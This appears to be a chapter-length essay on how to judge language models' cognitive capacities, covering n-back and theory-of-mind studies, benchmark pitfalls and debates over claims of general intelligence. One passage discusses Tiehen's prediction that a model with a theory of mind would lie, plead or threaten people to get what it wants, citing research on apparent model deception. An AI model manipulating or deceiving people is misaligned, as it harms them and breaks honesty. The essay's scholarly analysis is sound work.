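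In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. Someone who knows a language well still garbles sentences when tired. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction. As *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises his point, a difference in scores may come from how testers gave each the task rather than from what each can do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model that can't reply in the required format but still assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

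Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), say that models can be right for the wrong reasons but also "wrong for the wrong reasons". That is true, but it gives a model's defenders an easy excuse for its failures. Von Osten made a similar excuse when he said that Hans was playing pranks. Someone who blames a failure on an auxiliary factor should name the factor and either show that the model does better without it or find signs of it in the model's errors.

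### A memory test that models misunderstood

In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) looked for such signs in the n-back task, which psychologists use to study working memory. The participant sees one letter after another and must say whether each matches the letter *n* places earlier. An earlier study found that GPT-3.5 did much worse at two and three places back than at one, and concluded that the model could hold about three items in memory, much like a person.

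Hu and Lewis gave eight models lists of 24 letters, with instructions and a worked example. Each answer had to name the earlier letter, so the researchers could see which letter the model was using. The table gives the percentage of correct letters for four of the models.

| Model | One back | Two back | Three back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 51 | 43 |
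| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 57 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 99 | 93 |

When the instructions asked for the letter two places back, Qwen named the previous letter almost every time, from the start of the list to the end. We would say a person who did this had misunderstood the task. Even with short practice lists and a correction after each mistake, Qwen couldn't get two answers in a row right in ten attempts. Gemma began with the right task but drifted into naming the previous letter about halfway through. It drifted more when Hu and Lewis inserted one-back answers into its earlier replies, so its earlier mistakes were partly causing the drift.

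Llama continued to do fairly well as the task got harder. At eight, nine and ten places back it named the right letter 75%, 66% and 57% of the time, and after practice on easier versions 80%, 80% and 72%. (Hu and Lewis also report 90%, 90% and 85% for its answers of "same" or "different" after practice. Only eight letters in each list match, so a model that always answered "different" would get 67%.)

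A model that understood the task but couldn't find the letter from two places back might also use the previous one instead. The results therefore don't rule out a limit on retrieval, and Hu and Lewis claim only that misunderstanding is at least part of the cause. That still undermines the earlier study's comparison with human memory, which assumed that GPT-3.5 was doing the task it was scored on.

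### Lacking the human method

Some sceptics predict that a system will fail a task before anyone has tested it. They argue that people do the task by a certain method, and that the system can't do it because it doesn't use that method. This argument denies the antecedent unless the method is the only one that works.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, discuss other researchers' suggestion that certain visual reasoning tasks need feedback, meaning connections that carry signals from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. Funke and colleagues found that feedback might not be necessary for these tasks. People may well use it, but that shows at most that feedback is one way to succeed.

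Millière and Rathkopf describe a related mistake, mechanistic chauvinism, as dismissing a capacity because the system doesn't achieve it in a human way. The primatologist Frans de Waal had earlier accused people who refuse to see human-like traits in other animals of "anthropodenial". A sceptic about a language model can avoid the fallacy by arguing that the human method is necessary, but a single success without that method would refute the argument.

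### Sally's marble

Psychologists call the ability to track what others believe, want and intend "theory of mind". Since 2023, researchers have disputed whether language models have it, and most of the evidence comes from false-belief tasks. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child hearing the story then has to say where Sally will look for the marble.

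The right answer is the basket. A child who answers only from their own knowledge will say the box. Children usually begin to get it right at about four. The task depends on Sally being wrong, because if she had watched Anne move the marble, a child tracking only the marble would also give the right answer.

A program could say "basket" because it always names the first container. The psychologist Michal Kosinski designed his test to rule out such habits. Each of his 40 tasks consisted of a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task, which someone guessing between two answers would do once in 256 attempts. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the stories by hand, so that no model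 could have memorised them. Two versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds had in earlier studies.

Stored answers can't explain this score if the stories were new, and neither can a habit of naming the first container. But a model might have learned from other stories that people who leave the room are usually wrong about where to find anything moved while they were out. This shortcut relies on a person's absence rather than their belief, and it works in ordinary false-belief stories because the person who leaves is also the one with the false belief.

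### Transparent bags

The psychologist Tomer Ullman had already responded to an early version of Kosinski's work in 2023 by altering the stories so that the familiar answer was no longer correct. In one of the original stories, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn, and she can't see inside it. Ullman made the bag transparent. A system that tracks what she can see should now answer that she believes it contains popcorn, but one that continues a familiar kind of story should still answer "chocolate". GPT-3.5 passed the original but often failed altered stories like this one.

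These errors are evidence that GPT-3.5 was following a script, because the script predicts the particular wrong answer it gave. They are weaker evidence that it couldn't represent beliefs at all. It might have failed to connect the word "transparent" with being able to see the popcorn, which would be a gap in its knowledge of bags. Ullman also needed the auxiliary assumption that somebody with a theory of mind would find the changes trivial.

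In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan, Albergo and colleagues checked that assumption by giving altered stories to 757 people. The GPT models did poorly, as Ullman had found, but people also failed on half of the alterations. So, at least for those alterations, it is false that anyone with a theory of mind will answer correctly. Strachan and colleagues couldn't tell whether people and models had stuck to the familiar script or had overlooked physical facts, such as that someone can see into a transparent container.

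### Curtains and caution

The altered stories were a side experiment. In the main study, Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with 1,907 people on five kinds of test, adding new items to the four that were already public. Nearly all the people and models answered the standard false-belief stories correctly, so those stories no longer distinguished between them. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints, and on a set of "strange stories" that involve things like misdirection. It did worse than people on the faux pas test, but LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, did better than people on that one.

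In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will get some new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and only "no" is scored as correct. GPT-4 usually answered that the story didn't make this clear. Strachan and colleagues examined 349 responses and found only two that said the speaker had known.

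This pattern suggested that GPT-4 could work out what Lisa probably believed but didn't give a definite answer. The researchers therefore asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, and GPT-4 answered correctly every time. Its original answer was also reasonable, since nothing in the story establishes what Lisa knew.

The right answer to the key question is "no" in every faux pas story, so a program that always attributes ignorance would get a perfect score. GPT-4's success on the reworded question has the same weakness, because "she didn't know" is always the likelier answer. Strachan and colleagues then varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, and concluded that LLaMA2's advantage was illusory and might reflect a bias towards attributing ignorance, whereas GPT-4's low score came from excessive caution. If they are right, anyone judging by the scores would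 have wrongly concluded that LLaMA2 understood Lisa's mind better than GPT-4 did.

### Predicting what Jason will do

A model might also have a theory of mind that differs from ours, in which case comparing its answers with people's would be unfair. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for this. They define a theory of mind as a set of principles about how beliefs and desires cause actions. A model with such a theory should apply it in the same way to different situations, and should use it both to predict actions from mental states and to infer mental states from actions. They tested GPT-4o in November 2024.

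In their first setting, a man named Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. The prompt says what fruit is in each container, what Jason believes is in each and which fruit he likes, and GPT-4o must predict which container he will open. In the second, he is at a film festival and chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. The prompt describes film genres instead of fruit, and the less convenient option requires a longer wait instead of a walk. The researchers wrote a simple rule-based model of how people predict such choices and tested all 243 combinations of beliefs, preferences and contents in each setting.

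In an earlier version of the paper, Muchovej and colleagues report that GPT-4o agreed with the human-like model 87% of the time about the containers and 60% of the time about the films. A program that always answered "box" would have scored 85% on the containers, because Jason should open the nearby box unless he thinks it holds only fruit he dislikes and the basket holds something better.

But GPT-4o wasn't following that rule, since it answered "box" only 74% of the time. The published percentages can be combined to count its errors. Under the human-like model, Jason goes to the basket in 36 of the 243 cases. GPT-4o gave that answer in 34 of those 36, but also in 29 cases where he had no reason to walk. With the films, it chose the later screening in all 36 cases where the human-like model predicts it. Its only errors there were 97 cases where it also chose the later screening, though Jason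 could have gone to the earlier one.

A model that ignored Jason's beliefs and desires would be unlikely to get nearly all of the basket cases right while choosing the basket only a quarter of the time. But the 36 cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they repeat just four combinations of belief and desire with different actual contents. The pattern for the films suggests that GPT-4o gave too little weight to an 85-minute wait. The two settings, which Muchovej and colleagues call logically equivalent, are equivalent only within their model. Someone might reasonably expect a festival-goer to treat an 85-minute wait differently from a short walk.

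Their consistency test doesn't depend on comparing walking with waiting. Suppose the researchers tell GPT-4o that Jason likes only apples and went to the basket, and it infers what he believed. If they then give it that belief, it should predict that he goes to the basket. In the fruit setting, GPT-4o's inferences led back to the original action between 56% and 78% of the time, depending on whether it had to infer beliefs, desires or both. In the film setting, the range was 81% to 89%. If GPT-4o were using a single theory in both directions, it would score close to 100%.

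This counts against the suggestion that GPT-4o reliably used an unfamiliar but coherent theory of its own. It doesn't show that GPT-4o had no representation of beliefs. Muchovej and colleagues didn't test people for consistency, so we don't know how often a person's inferences about Jason would lead back to the right container. They also tested only one model, though they expect others to perform similarly.

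### Learning causes from text

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, the philosopher Tiehen (2026) gives a reason to doubt the capacity even when the answers are right. He also regards theory of mind as a causal theory and follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in holding that nobody can learn causes from correlations alone. For example, church records from Murcia in Spain show that rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The records fit the explanation that prayer brings rain, but they also fit the more plausible explanation that droughts lead people to pray and, in that region, tend to end in rain. A system can therefore choose between the two only if it starts with some causal assumptions.

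Tiehen proposes that language models learn only which words go with which, and that they answer theory-of-mind questions from the statistics of words such as "believes" and "pain". In the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as visible as the word "crying", so a model doesn't have to infer a hidden cause as somebody watching Joanna would. If so, success on a benchmark doesn't show that the model has a causal theory of other minds. Tiehen thus offers an argument for why a system of this kind couldn't have the capacity, rather than only calling it "just statistics".

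The argument depends on Pearl's claim about learning, which Tiehen grants is controversial. Unlike a table of rainfall, text also contains descriptions of experiments, reports of what happened after people intervened, and often explicit statements of what caused what. The dispute is largely about whether a system can learn about causes from such descriptions without already having some idea of causation. When developers reward models for their own actions, they are also no longer training them only on records of what others did.

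Tiehen also predicts that a model with a theory of mind should use it constantly, pleading, lying or making threats to get what it wants from people, and he thought there was little sign of this. His argument is another one from failure, and it relies on the large auxiliary assumptions that the model has goals that manipulating people would serve and that its developers haven't trained it to behave otherwise. Many people understand others well without threatening them. Tiehen accepts that research on apparent deception by models could bear on his conclusion.

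In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) measured how well language statistics might explain people's sensitivity to what others know. They took 192 short passages written for this purpose in an earlier study, and compared the probabilities that 41 open-weight models (models anyone can download) gave to the object's two possible locations. Fourteen models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the object move. The best model got 74.5% right, while people got 82.7%. Trott and colleagues conclude that language statistics explain some sensitivity to what others know, but not as much as people show.

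Larger models did better, by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and the models tested were fairly small, so larger ones may close the gap with people. If they did, someone who thinks that language models only learn statistics would conclude that statistics are enough to match people on this task, but the same accuracy figures would also fit the conclusion that the larger models had learned more than statistics.

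### Newer models

The models that failed Ullman's stories are long out of date. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested newer models trained to reason, including GPT-5, Claude and Grok-4. They wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, since Ullman's were public and might have entered the training data. The reasoning models coped better with altered stories and reworded prompts, so sticking to a familiar script explains their answers much less well than it explains GPT-3.5's. De Haan and colleagues think the models have become more reliable at finding the right answer and haven't acquired a new kind of reasoning about minds. They treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it, so they don't try to settle whether anything more lies behind the answers.

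A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked models to assign probabilities to where a character thinks an object is. GPT-4o-mini assigned only 12–35% to the container that matched the character's false belief. Its answers often seemed to reflect where the object could be instead. GPT-4o assigned 43% or about 77%, depending on the condition. GPT-5 assigned about 100% in every condition, so information about the object's real location didn't influence its answer.

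Games have an opponent that reacts to what the player does, so they test something that no story can. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models played an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the employee's choices over 150 rounds. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with disguised labels, it adjusted to simpler and cleverer opponents and did better than people.

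Remembering how false-belief stories end doesn't help in these games, but a player can win by picking up regularities in the opponent's moves, without attributing beliefs to anyone. The opponent here was a short program and arguably had no beliefs. Sohail and colleagues compared several mathematical models of the players' choices, including one that learns only from rewards and one that anticipates how the opponent will react. If the anticipating model fits best, that is evidence against simple reward learning, but not against strategies that nobody has modelled.

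Three older models also earned far more when the prompt made them predict the employer's choice before choosing their own. GPT-4.1 went from 18.5 to 27.8 on the study's payoff scale, which put it level with people, so its score without the prompt understated what it could do. The prompt may have brought out a hidden ability to read the opponent in GPT-4.1, whose predictions were better than chance. But DeepSeek's payoff rose from 18.0 to 25.1 with predictions no better than chance, and Gemini's rose from 14.2 to 22.4 with predictions worse than chance, so those two models can't have gained by predicting the employer accurately. Players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped simply by making the models less repetitive.

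GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and none of these studies tested a model released in 2026.

### Errors that the score hides

Two systems with the same score, or even the same kind of weakness, can make quite different mistakes. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tests and compared their errors with those of people in earlier studies. One was the Stroop test, in which participants name a colour while ignoring a word that may name a different one.

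| Measure | People | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|
| False-belief stories: correct | 98.3% | 77.2% |
| Stroop: correct when word and colour agree | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Stroop: correct when they conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Stroop: answered with the word when they conflict | 4.2% | 37.6% |
| Two-back: reported a match for an ordinary non-matching letter | 7.1% | 32.8% |

Conflicting words make both people and the models less accurate, but the models lost far more accuracy and often just gave the word as their answer. Someone who checked only whether accuracy fell would miss this difference and might infer that both have the same trouble ignoring a word. In the two-back test, letters that had appeared recently but in the wrong place misled both people and models. The models, including most of the larger ones, also reported matches for many letters that shouldn't have misled anyone. Hou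 and colleagues conclude that a shared effect doesn't establish a shared mechanism.

Some of the models' failures came from how they had to reply. In one test, 54 models classified strings of letters and bet high or low on each answer. Thirty-seven always made the same bet, including Gemma 3 27B, which classified 86.7% of the strings correctly but always bet low. These constant bets are weak evidence that the models couldn't distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, because when the researchers labeled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, most of the models kept choosing the same letter whatever it stood for. In a separate quiz, the models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's stated confidence did. The models' own stated confidence was a much poorer guide and didn't reflect this internal information well.

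Hou and colleagues didn't test people on the text versions, test closed models such as GPT-5, or check for contamination. The differences between the models and people therefore partly reflect the change of format, and they can't be assumed to hold for the strongest models.

Marina Mancoridis and colleagues look for a different kind of error in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They argue that exams for people can be short because people misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, so a student who defines it correctly can usually use it as well. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way no person would, in which case a correct definition is little evidence that it can use the concept. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. Asked to fill a gap in such a poem, it supplies a word that doesn't rhyme,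 and then correctly says that the word doesn't rhyme. Across a range of concepts, the models they tested nearly always defined them well but often failed to recognise, write or edit examples.

Examiners assume from experience with people that anyone who can define a concept can also apply it, and these errors undermine that assumption. They don't show that the models understood nothing, because GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise its own mistake even though it failed to apply the scheme. Whether it understood the concept depends on how many of these abilities the word "understanding" requires.

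### Whether people would pass

A critic who treats every mistake as proof that a capacity is missing will have to deny it to people as well. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging other creatures and machines against an inflated picture of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against this in tests of grammar, where critics may demand near-perfect scores from a network but excuse people's slips as performance errors.

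Kosinski's rule that a model must get all eight stories right is harsh on anyone who is occasionally careless. People in the study by Trott and colleagues got 82.7% of the passages right. Someone with that chance of getting each of eight independent stories right would get all eight only about 22% of the time, roughly the rate at which GPT-3.5 solved Kosinski's tasks. This isn't an estimate of how people would do on his test, because the passages were different and each person completed only one.

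Human failures don't excuse a model's failures altogether. People who fail a story about a bag show in the rest of their lives that they can follow what others believe, while a model's record elsewhere may be less clear. People and models may also fail the same story for different reasons. Strachan and colleagues found that people failed on half of the alterations, but couldn't say whether they had overlooked details such as a transparent container. Researchers could find out by pointing out that the bag is transparent, asking what the character can see, and then repeating the question about her belief. Someone who had merely overlooked the detail should now answer correctly. If a model said that she can see the popcorn but still answered "chocolate", that would be much better evidence that it doesn't connect what people see with what they believe.

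## The argument in disputes over machine understanding and general intelligence

People who claim that machines understand language or have general intelligence usually point to many different successes at once. No single shortcut is likely to explain them all. Their opponents therefore argue less about particular tests than about what a machine's success is evidence of.

### The comment in *Nature*

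In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in *Nature* that current language models have human-level general intelligence. They start from an informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their main argument, which is that we don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We go by what they say and do, and Chen and colleagues think we should treat machines the same way. In numbered steps:

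1. We are right to credit people with general intelligence on the basis of what they say and do.
2. We should judge machines by the same standard.
3. Current language models do at least as well as many of the people we credit with general intelligence.
4. Therefore, we should credit these models with general intelligence.

This argument doesn't affirm the consequent, and it doesn't need the premise that only an intelligent system could succeed. But it works only if success is as good evidence of intelligence in a machine as in a person, which most of the replies dispute.

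For line 3, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels, which Johnson describes in an article for their university. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The next is expert work, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They say that models have reached the first two levels, and that the third can't be a requirement because hardly any humans reach it. As evidence of conversational ability, Johnson mentions a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the humans for humans.

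Chen and colleagues dismiss several other proposed requirements. They argue that intelligence doesn't depend on movement, because Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that a system doesn't need goals of its own, because the Oracle of Delphi spoke only when asked a question. Commenters at Daily Nous found these answers too quick. Daniel Story noted that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, and then call it an anthropocentric bias to include control of the body. Will Conner added that people might well call a disembodied alien intelligent without meaning that it had *general* intelligence. Chen and colleagues could reply that moving isn't a cognitive task. But the more tasks they exclude because models can't do them, the weaker the claim in line 3 becomes.

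They also say that a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. On this definition, a tester can establish that a model has one just by asking it enough "what if" questions. The researchers who edited the Othello network's activations looked instead for an internal record of the board that the network's predictions depended on. A critic who says that language models lack a world model may mean that they lack this kind of record, for which good answers are only indirect evidence.

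### Matching verdicts, different judgment

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus come close to the formal objection in their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their letter to *Nature*. They accept that general intelligence would presumably produce strong benchmark scores, but deny that such scores are enough to show general intelligence, because quite different processes can produce similar behaviour.

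In 1964 Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen. They did have the capacity the experiment tested, and the mistake would be to infer from their success that they could also reason flexibly.

More recently, language models often agreed with people about how reliable a news source was. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back and explain what was missing, whereas the models gave confident verdicts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that matching outputs had concealed a difference in judgment. However, they found this difference by looking at other behaviour, the models' confidence and the reasons they gave. The example is a good argument against relying on final verdicts alone, but it doesn't show that behaviour is poor evidence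 of judgment.

Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that automation by AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that few firms see meaningful returns. But a forecast for the whole economy depends on costs, regulation and how fast firms change their habits, as well as on what AI can do. They also say that models struggle with long tasks, but METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, though uncertain, make that claim harder to maintain.

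Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the definition of artificial general intelligence. They prefer older accounts, including that of Legg and Hutter (2007), who defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This preference fits poorly with their complaint about judging intelligence by behaviour, because Legg and Hutter's definition depends only on what an agent achieves. If they accept it, they can argue that the tests so far cover too narrow a range of environments, but not that the wrong process would disqualify a system that succeeded in all of them.

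### When the designers know the mechanism

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, argues that people and language models aren't comparable black boxes. We don't fully know how human minds produce behaviour, and have no alternative to explaining it by intelligence. But engineers built language models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci considers this principle enough to explain what the models do without also attributing intelligence to them.

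Like "it's just statistics", this explanation doesn't predict which questions a model will get right. Even a complete account of the mechanism wouldn't show that intelligence was absent, any more than a complete account of a person's neurons would. Vannacci accepts that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle, but demands evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully explain its behaviour. No computer whose designers understood it could provide such evidence, since its program and inputs explain everything it does.

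In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had already criticised arguments like this one. They ask the sceptic what token prediction is supposed to explain. If it explains how the model understands questions, the sceptic has conceded that the model understands them. If understanding isn't part of what needs explaining, the sceptic has assumed from the start that the model has none. This objection is clever but not quite fair, because the sceptic can describe the facts neutrally. Both sides agree that the model produces certain strings of words in reply to others, and they can argue about whether the best explanation of this mentions understanding.

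### Judging people and machines by the same standard

Turing defended something like line 2 in 1950. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) take his point to be that we shouldn't assume a machine can't think just because it is a machine. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's example of a pen-pal. If we had corresponded with someone for a lifetime, we wouldn't need to meet them to conclude they had a mind. Harnad thinks it would be arbitrary to withdraw that conclusion on learning that the pen-pal was a machine.

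The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees in a comment at Daily Nous. He says that a quick look is usually enough to tell whether something in a grocery store is real fruit, but would not be if he knew that many people had been making objects that merely look like fruit. We likewise know that other people have human brains, grew up and went to school, and that a large team of engineers built the language model. He considers using this information good reasoning about evidence, not bias.

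Under Bayes' rule, it can be fair to treat the same exam result differently for a person and a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law exam is passed by 95% of the people who can reason about law and 2% of those who can't. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 47.5, and raises the probability that a person can reason about law from 0.2 to 0.92. A model that can't reason about law may still have absorbed thousands of past answers. If 60% of such models would pass, and 95% of the models that can reason, the ratio is only about 1.6, and a pass raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.28. Chen and colleagues rightly remark that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for models, but we do so because we already know a great deal about human beings.

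Maudlin's fruit example also shows how more evidence could change the verdict. A wax pear can look right, but it won't taste right or contain seeds that grow. If someone plants the seeds and gets a pear tree, the number of wax pears in the shop no longer matters. The equivalent for a language model is a test that models without the capacity would be unlikely to pass. The 60% could fall a long way on an exam made up entirely of new cases.

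When another commenter asked whether any performance could be good enough, Maudlin said no, because a large enough look-up table, like Block's machine, could produce the same output. His answer goes too far, since he had just described the inference as one to the best explanation, which doesn't have to guarantee its conclusion. He adds that language models now prove that an unintelligent system can produce good output without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

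The comparison with people can also be unfair to machines. A critic may contrast a model's pattern-matching with human reasoning at its best, a mistake Buckner calls anthropofabulation. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro restates Buckner's point that much human thinking relies on rules of thumb and pattern recognition, and that an accurate description of it would sound a lot like the "mere statistical correlation" critics find in AI. If a student can reason about law while relying on familiar examples, evidence that a model relies on familiar examples doesn't show that it can't reason.

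Buckner's point doesn't refute Maudlin's, because one is about the standard for reasoning and the other is about how often a system would pass without meeting that standard. Knowing that someone has a human brain makes it more likely that they meet the standard, but it doesn't justify setting it higher than people do.

### Meaning from text alone

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller rest their case on what models learn from, and it would stand even if every test score were genuine. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, call any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, "form". They define meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, which is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use it to communicate. To understand an expression is to get from *e* to *i*. When someone says "Open the window!", what they want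 to communicate is about a window, which isn't a piece of language. They then argue:

1. Meaning relates expressions to something outside language.
2. A system trained only on expressions doesn't get enough information to learn what they are related to.
3. Therefore, a system trained only on expressions can't learn meaning.

They illustrate this with a story about a very intelligent octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, but it never sees the islands. Eventually it cuts the cable and pretends to be one of the speakers. It gets through small talk easily. When the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because that reply had often followed similar messages. But it can't help when a bear chases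 her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks.

The story contains a rival explanation of success in conversation. The reply about the catapult seems to make sense only because the woman assumes that whoever sent it meant something by it, and interprets it accordingly. That may explain why people find a chatbot's sympathy convincing, but it doesn't explain why a system succeeds when nobody has to interpret its answer charitably, for instance when a computer checks its proof. Bender and Koller also cite findings that BERT relied on cue words and shared words. I take these findings to be their best evidence about the models of the time, but line 3 doesn't depend on them.

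The argument depends mainly on line 2, and Bender and Koller's octopus is an unhelpful comparison there. The octopus had overheard two people chatting, whereas a language model's corpus includes books about bears, ropes and weapons. In 2019, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear emergency, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" They predicted that a system trained only on form would fail any sufficiently sensitive test, a claim that could prove false. If such a system now gave the woman facing the bear workable advice, they would have to show that it failed some harder test, or withdraw the prediction. They could still say that it didn't understand its advice, but only on the basis of their theory of meaning.

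The argument also doesn't cover many current models. Bender and Koller restrict it to systems trained only to predict strings, and developers now train models further on people's reactions to their answers. A person who marks an answer as unhelpful gives the model some information about what the question was meant to get, which is information about meaning by their definition. Critics could say that this isn't enough, but line 2 doesn't specify how much information a model needs.

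In the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), Leiter says that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to their training on written decisions, which don't mention the unwritten considerations that often settle a case. If he is right, the models lack important knowledge about judges. But law students understand English, so this gap isn't evidence that the models can't understand language.

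### "It answered my question"

Cappelen and Dever think that theories of meaning are the wrong place to start. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France and it says "Paris", we can observe that it understood the question and answered it. They build the rest of their case on observations of this kind:

1. ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them.
2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers about a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things has beliefs.
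3. Anything that answers questions performs actions, and anything that performs actions has intentions and goals.
4. Therefore, ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

They add similar steps for reasoning and for knowing what words mean, and conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. (They leave consciousness aside.)

The argument sounds like functionalism, roughly the view that to have a mental state is to have a state that plays the right role, whatever the system is made of. Cappelen and Dever deny presupposing this. They treat the links in lines 2 and 3 as evidence, not as definitions, so they can accept that Searle's room or Block's machine would have no mind. Similarly, someone who finds a man standing over a corpse with a knife has good reason to think he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. This is a sound reply to critics who rely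 on mere possibilities, but it doesn't answer someone who says that language models are a likely case of success without understanding.

Whether the argument begs the question depends on what "answers" means in line 1. In a weak sense, a pocket calculator answers questions about multiplication. Critics can accept that ChatGPT answers questions in this sense, but then line 3 fails, because a calculator has no intentions. In a stronger sense, answering means saying something in order to inform someone. Line 3 is plausible in that sense, but critics deny that anyone has observed ChatGPT answering this way.

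To support the stronger reading, Cappelen and Dever argue that people detect minds with well over 99% accuracy, since we hardly ever mistake a person for a mindless thing or a refrigerator for a thinker. ELIZA fooled people only briefly, if at all. They conclude that when vast numbers of people talk to a language model and judge that it understands them, this is strong evidence that it does. This is an independent argument, so they aren't simply assuming their conclusion.

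But people's past success in attributing minds is also compatible with a much cruder rule, that anything capable of a long, sensible conversation has a mind. Someone who followed this rule would have been right about people and ordinary objects, and would soon have seen through ELIZA. They would also attribute a mind to ChatGPT whether or not it had one. The past successes don't show how reliable the rule is for fluent machines, because until recently there weren't any. Cappelen and Dever notice a version of this problem in a footnote, and reply that people also attribute minds to fictional creatures with very unusual bodies. But in fiction the author decides who has a mind, so these attributions can't show that people are accurate.

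They have better examples against demanding a theory first. We find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to her, not by applying a theory of what a language is. We can see that a robot walks without knowing what walking consists of. But Nora is a person, so Maudlin's background knowledge applies to her. The robot example works for capacities that consist in doing something, such as walking or multiplying. Critics like Searle deny that understanding is such a capacity, and watching the robot doesn't tell us whether they are right.

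Cappelen and Dever also call it a fallacy to treat poor performance as evidence that a capacity is missing. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, yet nobody doubts that they have minds. But Cappelen and Dever say that correct answers are evidence of knowledge, so by the rule of probability that Rushing used, wrong answers must be at least slight evidence against it. A child's mistakes hardly matter because we have so much other evidence about children.

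### How far debunking arguments succeed

Grzankowski and colleagues call people who accept at least some claims that language models have mental states "inflationists", and people who reject all of them "deflationists". They examine two ways deflationists try to debunk such claims, one of which is to show that a model's success is fragile. In their example, a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests, so the tutor should suspect that the student cheated or memorised the questions.

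Grzankowski and colleagues accept that fragility can lower our confidence that a model has a capacity, but they think it often has an explanation compatible with the model having that capacity. A model that can't count the letters in "strawberry" may have received the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", in which case the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People make predictable mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, although it was Noah's ark. Nobody concludes from this mistake that people can't understand questions. Some early or small models made the same mistake.

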